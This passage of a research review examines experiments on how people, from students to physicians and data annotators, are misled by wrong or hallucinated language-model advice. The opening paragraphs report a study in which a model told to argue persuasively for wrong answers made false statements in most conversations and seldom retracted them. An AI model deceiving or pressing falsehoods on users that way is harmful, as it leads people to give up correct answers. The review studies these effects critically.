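Jones and colleagues instructed the model to argue for its assigned answer as persuasively as it could, and allowed it to make things up. When it argued for a wrong answer, it made false statements in 94% of conversations. It gave up a false position in only 8% of conversations. A chatbot that hallucinates in ordinary use hasn't been instructed to persuade, so it may state the same falsehood in passing and may withdraw it when the user objects. The shares of students persuaded are therefore better evidence about deliberate deception than about unintentional error.

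In the third experiment, one-line hints labelled as coming from an AI assistant gave an answer but no reasons. On the fifth question, 17% of the students abandoned their right answer after a hint, compared with 42% after a conversation. If people gave up answers they felt sure of mainly because of automation bias, the hints should have been nearly as effective as the conversations. The students seem to have responded mostly to the model's reasons, and a hallucinating model can also give reasons.

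Honest errors can be more persuasive than deliberate ones. In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues used both people and a newer model, GPT-5, as advisers. Human advisers who argued for a false answer they had chosen themselves at the start persuaded 43% of their partners on the final question. Those who had first chosen the right answer and then had to argue against it persuaded only 26%. People may defend a falsehood better when they believe it. It is unknown whether something similar is true of language models.

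In the same experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people of a false answer to the final question 63% of the time, compared with 33% for human advisers. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI. Its messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers' and contained far more mathematics. The gap could come from a preference for machines, better arguments or both.

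The effect of feedback is more likely than the percentages to apply to unintended errors. Every student in the third experiment who talked to the always-wrong assistant faced the same kind of persuasion, so its strength cannot explain why those with feedback resisted more. Users of ordinary chatbots also need some way to find out that an answer was wrong, but people who ask about history, their career or their health may wait months for that information or never get it.

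### Errors that models made by themselves

Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*. Their 162 participants came from an online recruitment site and reported medical training or experience, so they were not typical members of the public. Each answered about six questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, read an AI analysis of each question and could then change their answer. Eight models wrote the analyses, and any errors were the models' own.

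Participants' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% with AI advice. The models were right in 65% of cases. Participants switched to the right answer 36% of the time when they started out wrong and the AI was right. They gave up a right answer 10% of the time when the AI was wrong, which means an RSR of about 90%. With these rates, the formula for the net effect of advice gives an expected gain of about 11 points, close to the actual gain of 11.8.

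An RSR of 90% is much higher than in the other experiments. The participants' medical training could have made them harder to mislead, and so could the design of the experiment. They committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and they saw the correct answer after revising their own. They also read a fixed analysis instead of exchanging arguments with an assistant.

The wrong analyses may have helped more than they hurt. In 32 cases, a participant changed a wrong answer to the right one after reading an analysis that reached a wrong conclusion. The reported rates imply only about 15 changes from right to wrong after such analyses. An analysis can contain useful facts about a disease and still draw the wrong conclusion. Some participants may also have corrected their answers just because they considered the question again.

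Cheng and colleagues focus mainly on the reverse case, where accurate text leads people to worse decisions. They call this rhetorical misalignment, meaning that the way a model presents information leads people to make worse decisions than the information would allow. Even when the AI's answer was correct, participants who started out right switched to a wrong answer 6% of the time (19 cases). One participant correctly judged that a patient with earwax and good hearing had no problem, then changed the answer because the AI stressed the risk of undiagnosed hearing loss.

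That example fits the theory, but the human data cannot isolate the effect of wording. The analyses differed in facts and reasoning as well as style, and participants explained their changes only after learning the correct answer. A direct test would give different groups the same facts in different words. Cheng and colleagues ran such a test, but with language models as the decision-makers, so it does not show how people would respond.

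The average also combines very different results across models. GPT-5.1 changed participants' answers from wrong to right in 26% of cases and from right to wrong in 2%. For a small model that was right half the time, the figures were 15% and 7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the eight, changed no right answers to wrong ones. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so current systems would probably produce a larger rise on the same questions than the one from 45.7% to 57.5%.

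### From chosen failures to average use

In most of these experiments the researchers fixed how often the AI was wrong, so the losses they measured don't represent average use. Shaw and Nave's first experiment measured the effects of both right and wrong advice against the same baseline, so its results can be used to estimate the effect at other error rates. Accuracy rose by 25.2 points when the chatbot was right and fell by 14.3 when it was wrong, so a chatbot that is right more than about 36% of the time would raise average accuracy on these problems. One that was right 90% of the time would raise it by about 21 points.

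The same calculation isn't possible for the film questions, because Marcoccia and colleagues had no group that received reliably correct advice. They chose details that online text rarely mentions and used a model that almost always got them wrong. When they put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, the models were often right on five of the six, though all three failed to name the car a character drives in an Italian comedy. A person who asked one of those models might have done better by giving its answer instead of saying "I don't know". The experiments also don't show whether people would decline to answer as rarely if they had seen the AI make mistakes, because nobody told participants which answers were wrong.

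Multiplying the measured loss by a realistic error rate could still underestimate the harm, because people may become less careful after a run of good answers. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues seemed to do this when feedback confirmed that the answers were good. Each of these rarer errors would then do more damage than an error in an experiment where half of the advice was wrong.

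## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

Doctors can check advice about a patient against their years of training, so they should recognise a wrong answer more easily than the public does. They also get more answers right on their own, so bad advice can turn more of their correct answers into wrong ones. Several experiments have tested how well their expertise protects them.

The clearest comparison of experience levels comes from a study that used no language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes the study, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

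| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggested rating was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more than half the time. These radiologists saw only a suggested rating, whereas a language model also gives reasons, which might help an expert spot a mistake or make the mistake more convincing.

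### Physicians trained to judge AI output

Doctors who have studied how language models fail might be harder to mislead. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with such doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered prompting and the critical evaluation of AI output. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wished, a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for each case. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

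Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician belonged to. According to the trial's advance registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, their final choice and sensible next steps. A physician could therefore choose the wrong diagnosis and still earn a decent score.

Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. Physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

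These averages cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Scores also varied more in the group with flawed advice, which would happen if physicians did badly on some cases and normally on the rest. But 28 points could be too high, because some of the loss may have come from the cases without errors. A physician who caught one error might have distrusted good advice on the next case, or run short of time after checking.

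Reading the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the others never saw the wrong advice, a 28-point loss across the whole group implies a loss of about 40 points among those who did.

Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes an earlier trial by the same team that included a group without AI. Among its 58 physicians, who had similar training, those with only conventional resources averaged 42.6%, and those who could also use a language model averaged 71.4%. A loss of 28 points in the later trial would put physicians at about 57% on the flawed cases, still above 42.6%. But the trials involved different physicians, the cases may not have been equally hard,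 and the later trial gave physicians ready-made recommendations.

The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it in the earlier trial. The physicians still outperformed the model in 31% of cases. These cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's context, according to LUMS, the Lahore university behind both trials.

Experiments with other AI systems have found that wrong advice can make clinicians less accurate than they are without help. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased predictions, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that accuracy fell to 61.7%, below the baseline. Accuracy was 63.9% when the system also explained its predictions, a difference that could be due to chance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation with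 223 health professionals in which incorrect recommendations also lowered accuracy below the baseline.

### Radiologists and a model's own mistakes

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared radiologists who had AI advice with a group who had none, and they left the model's own errors in place. The 101 American radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without a model. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

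| Format of the advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% (first diagnosis) | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

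The ranges in the last column separate cases where the explanation was correct from cases where it was not. Whether the explanation was correct made much less difference than the format.

In the main comparison, none of the three groups with AI did worse than the radiologists without it, even though GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong in four to seven of the 20 cases. In a further analysis adjusted for decision time and text length, the group with five diagnoses scored 4.8 points below the no-AI group. That adjustment is hard to interpret because the no-AI group had no advice to read.

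Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists find mistakes, while a list of five diagnoses makes them less likely to think of a sixth. The second effect can explain only part of the result, because in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, the right one was further down.

The benefit of step-by-step reasoning is also less certain than the 12-point gain suggests, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned this way and made errors on different cases in each format. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the model's correctness was the same in every format, radiologists shown the list scored 96% and those shown the reasoning scored 94%.

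The radiologists saw the advice before giving any answer, so nobody knows how many would have made the same mistake alone. The figures in the last column therefore overstate how often GPT-4 misled them. Among specialists working on cases in their own field, those who saw the step-by-step reasoning also did best.

### Who gains when the model is right

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, recruited 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital, seven at each of four levels of seniority, from doctors just past residency to consultant specialists in blood disease. Each physician first diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases without help, then diagnosed them again after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT running on OpenAI's o1, and a third time after reading the model's reasoning.

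The two groups without specialist training in blood disease improved after seeing the suggestions, and the differences between the four groups were then too small to distinguish from chance. The specialists showed no clear improvement, which fits the formula for the net effect of advice, since people who are usually right have little to gain.

When the model's list omitted the right diagnosis, physicians were much less likely to improve their answers, and reading the model's reasoning did not help. Yu and colleagues conclude that such lists often mislead physicians. But their analysis groups unchanged answers with answers that got worse. A list without the right diagnosis gives a physician little help in finding it, so the lists may mostly have failed to help and done little harm. The estimated odds of failing to improve were 46 times higher with such a list, but the plausible range is wide,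 from 6 to almost 5,900.

Physicians rated these incomplete lists as less useful, but they gave these ratings after the researchers had told them the true diagnosis, so the ratings may not mean that they had noticed the problem themselves.

### Lay people and clinicians judging skin disease

The strongest claims that expertise protects people come from a study of skin disease. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published it on August 4, 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

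An image classifier made the diagnoses in both experiments. Some participants also read an explanation that GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote to support the classifier's answer. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations seldom cited signs that were not in the image, but often relied on ambiguous ones. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, for example, GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other.

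Members of the public had to say whether each of 12 images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the images so that the classifier was right on ten and wrong on two. Participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% overall, but the effect depended on whether the AI was right. The table gives the change in percentage points for those who saw each type of advice:

| Type of advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
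| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis and confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the image | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Explanation written by GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations produced both the largest gain and the largest loss in accuracy. On average they still helped most, raising accuracy by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the diagnosis and confidence level alone. If the effects stayed the same at other error rates, written explanations would help more than the diagnosis and confidence level alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

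Most of the average improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. Half of the images showed melanoma, so the average implies that accuracy on those rose by only about one point. This difference matters because missing a melanoma is usually far worse than mistaking a harmless mole for one.

The physicians had a harder task, which was to look at images of many skin conditions and type up to three diagnoses. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI and 33% with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed. Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news report, that clinicians "were not tripped up by incorrect AI assistance".

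The data don't support so strong a conclusion, because the physicians' accuracy was low to begin with. Wrong advice with a written explanation lowered the public's accuracy by 21 percentage points from about 70%, which means they lost roughly 30% of their right answers. If physicians had lost the same proportion, their accuracy would have fallen by only about 3.5 points. Each physician saw only two or three wrong diagnoses, so a loss that small would be hard to detect.

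The physicians' resistance could also be partly due to caution about all advice, good or bad. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, far more often than the physicians were even with its help. The share of physicians with the right diagnosis in their top three rose from 16% to 60%. Many therefore seem to have added the AI's answer below their own. If they did the same with its wrong answers, those answers would not have changed their first diagnosis or its score.

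To separate expertise from task difficulty, Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the same cases as the physicians. They classed a larger share of the students as "deferential", meaning people who gave no right answers when the AI was wrong. This measure does not distinguish deference from lack of skill. A student who ignored the AI but could not diagnose the difficult images would count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw any advice, since people who are often wrong are more likely to miss all of the few cases where the AI was wrong.

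### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Some committed to their own answer first, while others saw the AI's answer from the start, then reconsidered after it disappeared. Among the public, seeing the AI's answer first raised the share of people who were deferential, by the researchers' measure, by an average of 8.4 percentage points, though this could be chance. Among physicians who read written explanations, the share rose by 19 points.

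The researchers recommend that clinicians form their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, to avoid anchoring on it, but the evidence for this is thin. They divided the 153 physicians among eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 in each, so a rise of 19 percentage points amounts to three or four people. Final accuracy did not differ detectably between the two orders, for either physicians or the public.

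*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on using language models for second opinions, describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues from the same year. Doctors in the trial diagnosed better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. This trial also gives little reason to insist on one order. But its result is an average over right and wrong advice, so seeing the AI's opinion first could still do more damage when that opinion is wrong.

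### Citations that make wrong advice convincing

Chanda and colleagues give the most direct evidence on how doctors with relevant training respond when a language model is wrong. They studied 46 physicians from 21 countries who all worked in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and includes passages from them with its answer. Meta's Llama-4 Scout generated CORA's answers, including the errors.

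Over 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers with CORA's help and abandoned 23 right ones, so their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Accuracy rose at every level of experience.

Before each final answer, physicians judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. Their verdicts on the passages were closely linked to the answers they abandoned:

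| Physician was right and CORA was wrong | Kept the right answer | Abandoned it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saw support in at least one citation | 8 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| Saw no support | 23 of 25 | 2 of 25 |

So 15 of the 23 right answers that physicians gave up were lost when they thought a citation supported CORA's mistake.

It was reasonable for physicians to trust answers that seemed well supported. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them saw support in a citation, and 66% of the time when they did not. Physicians who relied on apparent support corrected many of their own errors, but doing so did not protect them when a wrong answer looked well supported.

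Chanda and colleagues attribute the problem to the difference between a passage that is relevant and one that is enough to answer the question. A passage can discuss the right disease and the right drug without showing that the drug is the best choice for the patient. The physicians did not see the names of the guidelines or the textbook, so a source's reputation cannot explain why they found the passages convincing.

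It is less certain that the citations caused physicians to change their minds, because the researchers did not randomly assign which answers would appear supported. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already half persuaded by it might have read its sources more generously. Some wrong answers may also have been close to right, which would have made both the answers and their citations more attractive.

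The counts are also small. The plausible range for the share of right answers kept is 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it. These ranges don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

Other evidence suggests that citations do affect trust directly. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which people without expert training said they trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were picked at random. But the students who distrusted an assistant still followed it, so stated trust doesn't show how people will decide. Chanda and colleagues propose testing decisions by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only share their topic, or with no passages at all.

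A more accurate model would give users fewer wrong answers. CORA answered 93% of the benchmark questions correctly when it used GPT-5 instead of Llama-4 Scout. The remaining errors could be hard to catch if they came with equally convincing citations.

### Consultants and law students

Many professionals hand in longer documents, where one false claim can spoil otherwise good work. In the best-known experiment on such work, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting.

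Some of the consultants worked on 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as inventing and marketing a new product. Those who had the model completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality. The researchers gave other consultants a task designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. These consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company, and details in the notes changed what the figures seemed to show.

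On that task, 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, and those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to do so. The introduction to prompting did not prevent this. Because one group worked without AI, this experiment could show, unlike the Pakistani trial, that professionals can do worse with a language model than without one. However, the result is for one task, chosen because the model handled it badly, and newer models might well get it right.

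In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) looked for hallucinations in finished legal work. They gave advanced law students six tasks to complete with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources before it answers. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work overall. The work done with o1-preview contained some hallucinations, while the work done with Vincent AI contained about as many as the work done without AI.

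Retrieval may therefore keep some invented material out of legal documents. Practising lawyers might catch more errors than the students did, or check less because of pressure from clients. A real source can also fail to support the claim it is cited for, and the dermatologists' results suggest that trained readers often miss this.

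## Experiments on people who write or label data with a model's help

Some people use a model to help produce data, such as example conversations for training another model or labels that researchers use to count texts. Errors in this data can spread to every analysis and model that uses it. Many teams now have a model write the first version and a person check it, so the quality of the data depends on how well that person catches the model's mistakes.

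### Writing training conversations at IBM

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed experiment on written data, reported in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*. They asked 34 IBM employees to write answers to questions about leave, travel and benefits. The human resources department of a large company wanted to automate such answers with a language model. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task, would require many conversations in which every answer follows from a company document.

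Two people can write these conversations by playing a customer and a support agent, but that is slow. In the faster method, one worker plays the customer, a model drafts the agent's answers from the document, and the worker corrects each draft. Every corrected answer becomes a training example.

The experiment covered only the correction step. Each participant saw eight conversations that ended with a customer's question, each accompanied by a suggested answer and the relevant document, which averaged about 555 words. The researchers chose the eight from 302 conversations so that four suggestions were accurate and four were hallucinated. The hallucinated suggestions sounded relevant, but the document did not support them. The researchers warned participants that the AI could be wrong and told them to check its answers against the document.

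The researchers also gave each participant one of three cognitive forcing functions, which was active on half of the tasks:

- **Write first:** participants wrote their own answer before they saw the AI's, then kept theirs, took the AI's or combined the two.
- **Read first:** participants read the document and the conversation before the rest of the task appeared.
- **Highlighting:** the screen coloured the sentences in the document that were closest in meaning to the AI's answer.

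To measure data quality, three of the researchers independently wrote a reference answer for each task and then settled their differences. Four researchers divided up the responses and judged them with six yes/no questions:

| Aspect | Question about the response | Better answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | Does it contain information from the document? | Yes |
| Faithfulness | Does it contain information from outside the document? | No |
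| Accuracy | Is it accurate compared with the reference answer? | Yes |
| Accuracy | Does it address the customer's question? | Yes |
| Completeness | Does it contain everything in the reference answer? | Yes |
| Completeness | Is it missing key information from the reference answer? | No |

The published averages are consistent with a score from 0 to 6 that gives one point for each better answer. The two completeness questions are nearly the same question worded in opposite ways, so leaving out one important fact can lower the score by two points.

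### How workers used the hallucinated text

Responses scored an average of 5.77 when the suggestion was accurate and 4.34 when it was hallucinated, a drop of 1.43 points, or about a quarter of the scale.

Most workers noticed that something was wrong. They used the AI's text in 91.6% of responses when it was accurate and in 13.3% (about 18 of 136) when it was hallucinated. People in Shaw and Nave's experiments followed a chatbot's wrong advice far more often, but the IBM workers had a warning, a short document that could settle the question, and the job of checking. Those 18 or so responses are too few to explain all of the loss in quality.

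Ashktorab and colleagues found five ways workers used hallucinated text. Their examples come from a task about booking hotels for personal travel. The AI's suggestion that the customer could pay with the company's credit card contradicted the document's instruction to use a personal one.

| What the worker did | Final answer |
| --- | --- |
| Copied the suggestion exactly | Yes, you may use the company card |
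| Copied it with a small edit | Yes, you may use the company card that you received |
| Copied it and cut some words | Yes, you may use the company card (without the AI's "of course") |
| Copied it and added the right answer | Yes, you may use the company card. Book personal travel with your personal credit card |
| Copied it and added other text from the document | Yes, you may use the company card. Please review the travel policies |

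The fourth answer contradicts itself by giving both the right rule and the wrong one. This can't happen when a person has to pick one option on a multiple-choice question, and RAIR and RSR have no category for it. A customer who read only the first sentence would follow the wrong rule, and a model trained on the answer would learn from both rules.

Ashktorab and colleagues warn that writing first could encourage such answers, because a worker who already has a right answer may add the AI's wrong answer to it. They don't report how often each of the five patterns occurred or under which forcing function. There were only about 18 responses in total, so some patterns probably have just two or three examples.

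Workers also lowered quality when they ignored accurate suggestions. Many copied long passages from the document instead, whether or not the passages answered the question. Others kept the accurate suggestion but surrounded it with irrelevant policy text.

### Why the forcing functions did not clearly help

None of the three forcing functions significantly reduced the harm from hallucinated suggestions. Ashktorab and colleagues write in their introduction that the functions improved quality overall, but their test gives a p-value of 0.079, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

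*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Text Generation* (Ashktorab, Pan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reported more encouraging results for 11 people who had the write-first step on half of their tasks. With hallucinated suggestions, they scored 4.81 when they wrote first and 3.91 when they did not. Writing first made little difference with accurate suggestions, so hallucination lowered scores by about 1.0 point when people wrote first, compared with about 2.1 points when they did not.

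These 11 people appear to be the write-first group in the larger experiment. Both versions report the same survey averages, the same rates of using the AI's text, and some of the same comments. The larger experiment is therefore not an independent failure to replicate the first. It adds two other groups and a stricter analysis, in which the benefit of writing first can no longer be distinguished from chance. With only 22 hallucinated tasks on each side of the comparison, the experiment could easily miss a useful effect.

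The published coefficients show that the 11 people used the AI's hallucinated text in 5 of 22 tasks when they did not write first and in 2 of 22 when they did. Their use of its accurate text fell by the same amount, from 22 of 22 tasks to 19 of 22. Writing first may therefore have made people less likely to use any suggestion, without making them better at telling accurate suggestions from hallucinated ones.

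On tasks without any forcing function, the write-first group used the AI's text in 61% of responses, compared with 42% in the highlighting group. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people who had to write some answers from scratch saved effort by relying on the AI for the rest. The difference could also be due to chance or to differences between the people in each group.

Participants' comments point to practical problems with all three functions. One found it easier to edit the AI's answer than to write a new one, and another found that reading first only repeated what the next page showed. A participant who was given highlighting complained that it nearly always missed the passage with the answer. The software marked sentences that resembled the suggestion, but a sentence can resemble a false suggestion without supporting or contradicting it. Dermatologists had a similar problem with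 citations that discussed the right drug but did not support the AI's answer.

### Weaknesses of the IBM experiment

The main weakness is that the hallucinated suggestions always appeared on the same four tasks. If those tasks were harder than the others, responses to them would have been worse even with good suggestions, or with none.

There are signs that the tasks in the hallucinated group were harder. In one of the four tasks, a customer asked how many days of maternity leave they would get. The document did not give the number, so the reference answer was that the agent did not know and the customer had to speak to a manager. A worker who wrote only "I don't know" would have said nothing false but could have lost points for completeness and for using nothing from the document. In another task, the customer's question was so muddled that the reference answer began with a guess at what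 it meant. Models probably hallucinate more on such questions, which would make hard tasks more likely to be in the hallucinated group.

A better design would use more tasks, prepare both an accurate and a hallucinated suggestion for each, and randomly choose which one each worker saw. The study's statistical model accounts for differences between workers but not between tasks. Even if all four tasks with hallucinated suggestions had scored below all four with accurate ones, a random division of the eight tasks would produce that result one time in 70.

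The experiment also had no group without AI. The drop of 1.43 points is relative to the correct-AI baseline, so it cannot show whether hallucinated suggestions were worse than none. The write-first group's drafts could have served as a rough no-AI baseline, but the published results do not include scores for them.

The raters did not know which forcing function a worker had used, but they saw the AI's suggestion and the reference answer beside each response. So they could tell when the suggestion was hallucinated, which might have made them stricter.

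The researchers' grouping of workers also conflicts with how often they report that workers used accurate suggestions. They class 19 of the 34 workers as "underreliers", whom they define as people who never used an accurate suggestion. If 19 people had used none of their four accurate suggestions, the overall rate of use could not have exceeded 44%, yet the researchers report 91.6%. The figures would still conflict if "underreliers" meant people who ignored at least one accurate suggestion, because a 91.6% rate leaves only 11 or 12 ignored suggestions, too few for 19 people.

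The study then compares total quality scores between groups. People who used hallucinated text at least once averaged 34 to 36 points over the eight tasks, and the others averaged about 43. Each person has one total, so there are only 34 scores, but the analysis treats all 272 responses as independent, which greatly exaggerates the strength of the result. If the analysis simply counted each total eight times, correcting for that lowers the F statistic from 110 to about 12, which would still be very unlikely by chance. But the difference is unsurprising, because responses lose quality points for the same unsupported text that puts people in the low-scoring groups.

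The suggestions came from Flan-T5-XXL, a 2022 model, and a fine-tuned version of it. Current models would write longer, more polished answers and would probably get most of these questions right. The experiment is still good evidence that workers sometimes leave unsupported text in training data even when they have the source in front of them.

### Labels that can be wrong

Errors are easier to count when workers label data than when they write answers, because labeling is a simpler job. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes objective labels, which depend on features that anyone can verify, from subjective labels, which require interpretation. A model's suggestion for an objective label can be plainly wrong, whereas annotators may reasonably disagree with the model and with each other about a subjective label.

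Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested 2,784 online workers on a labelling task with objective answers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether the figure suggested beside each table, supposedly by an AI, was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and modelled the errors on those that language models had made in earlier work. They scored only the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

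Workers caught 82% of misspelled figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, for example from another year. They caught 31% of the errors they could find only by applying the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. This fits the idea that people accept wrong output when it is hard to check, although some of these workers may not have understood the rules.

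Researchers often have several people label each item and take the majority answer. That works well when most people are right, but it makes matters worse when most of them miss the same error. The last column below assumes that five annotators work independently and are equally likely to catch an error:

| Type of error | Caught by one annotator | Caught by a majority of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
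| Misspelled figure | 82% | 96% |
| Figure from the wrong cell | 77% | 92% |
| Figure that breaks the rules | 31% | 18% |

Agreement between annotators would also give a false impression of quality, because all five could approve the same wrong figure. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which annotators made more systematic errors when correcting a machine's labels and more random errors when working alone.

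Workers judged 66% to 68% of the suggestions correctly overall. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference. When workers had to type in the right figure after rejecting a suggestion, they rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, so accuracy barely changed. Workers who had seen three wrong suggestions at the start were no better at catching later errors than workers who had seen three right ones. This is consistent with the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where an assistant's bad record did little to protect people unless they learned the correct answers.

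Attitudes to AI were a better predictor. About 1,200 of the workers had answered a survey a week earlier, and those who viewed AI more favourably missed more of its errors. The sceptics were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions.

As in the IBM experiment, everyone received suggestions, so there is no no-AI baseline for these labels either.

### Labels that depend on judgement

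In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) compared annotators who worked alone with annotators who saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 3.1. Their main material was 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and Covid-19 vaccination. Five people labelled each quote, choosing from 20 labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". The experiment involved 410 annotators, including those in a partial repeat with conversations from Boston.

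When annotators worked alone, a majority of the five chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the interface presented them. All five chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked alone and 38% when the interface had already highlighted them.

GPT-4's suggestions changed what an analyst would conclude from the data. Unaided annotators attached the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes, making it the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination. Annotators who saw the suggestions attached it to 19, making it tied for second most common. A health department that used the second set of labels might decide to publish more statistics in response to a motive that unaided annotators rarely found.

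Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 without them, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They also felt more confident and believed they understood the task better. Their failure rate on test questions with widely agreed answers did not change significantly, so they were still paying some attention.

An earlier experiment suggests that experts can respond in the same way. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions. Their chance-corrected agreement with GPT-4 averaged 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. They also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions.

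Agreement rose for all four experts, but only from 60% to 62% for one, compared with 29% to 84% for another. The researchers' statistical test treats about 176 paragraphs as independent evidence, which makes the result look almost certain. If each expert is treated as one case, the probability that chance alone would produce such an average rise is about 9%. Schroeder and colleagues' much larger experiment is better evidence that the effect is real.

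Choi and colleagues also studied an earlier stage, when the experts chose the topics to look for. The two experts who worked without GPT-4 agreed on 27 topics. The two who saw its list agreed on 12, and mostly merged or removed its suggestions instead of adding their own. GPT-4's list lacked five topics that all four experts later included, among them policing and surveillance. Checking each suggested label carefully doesn't reveal a topic that is missing from the list.

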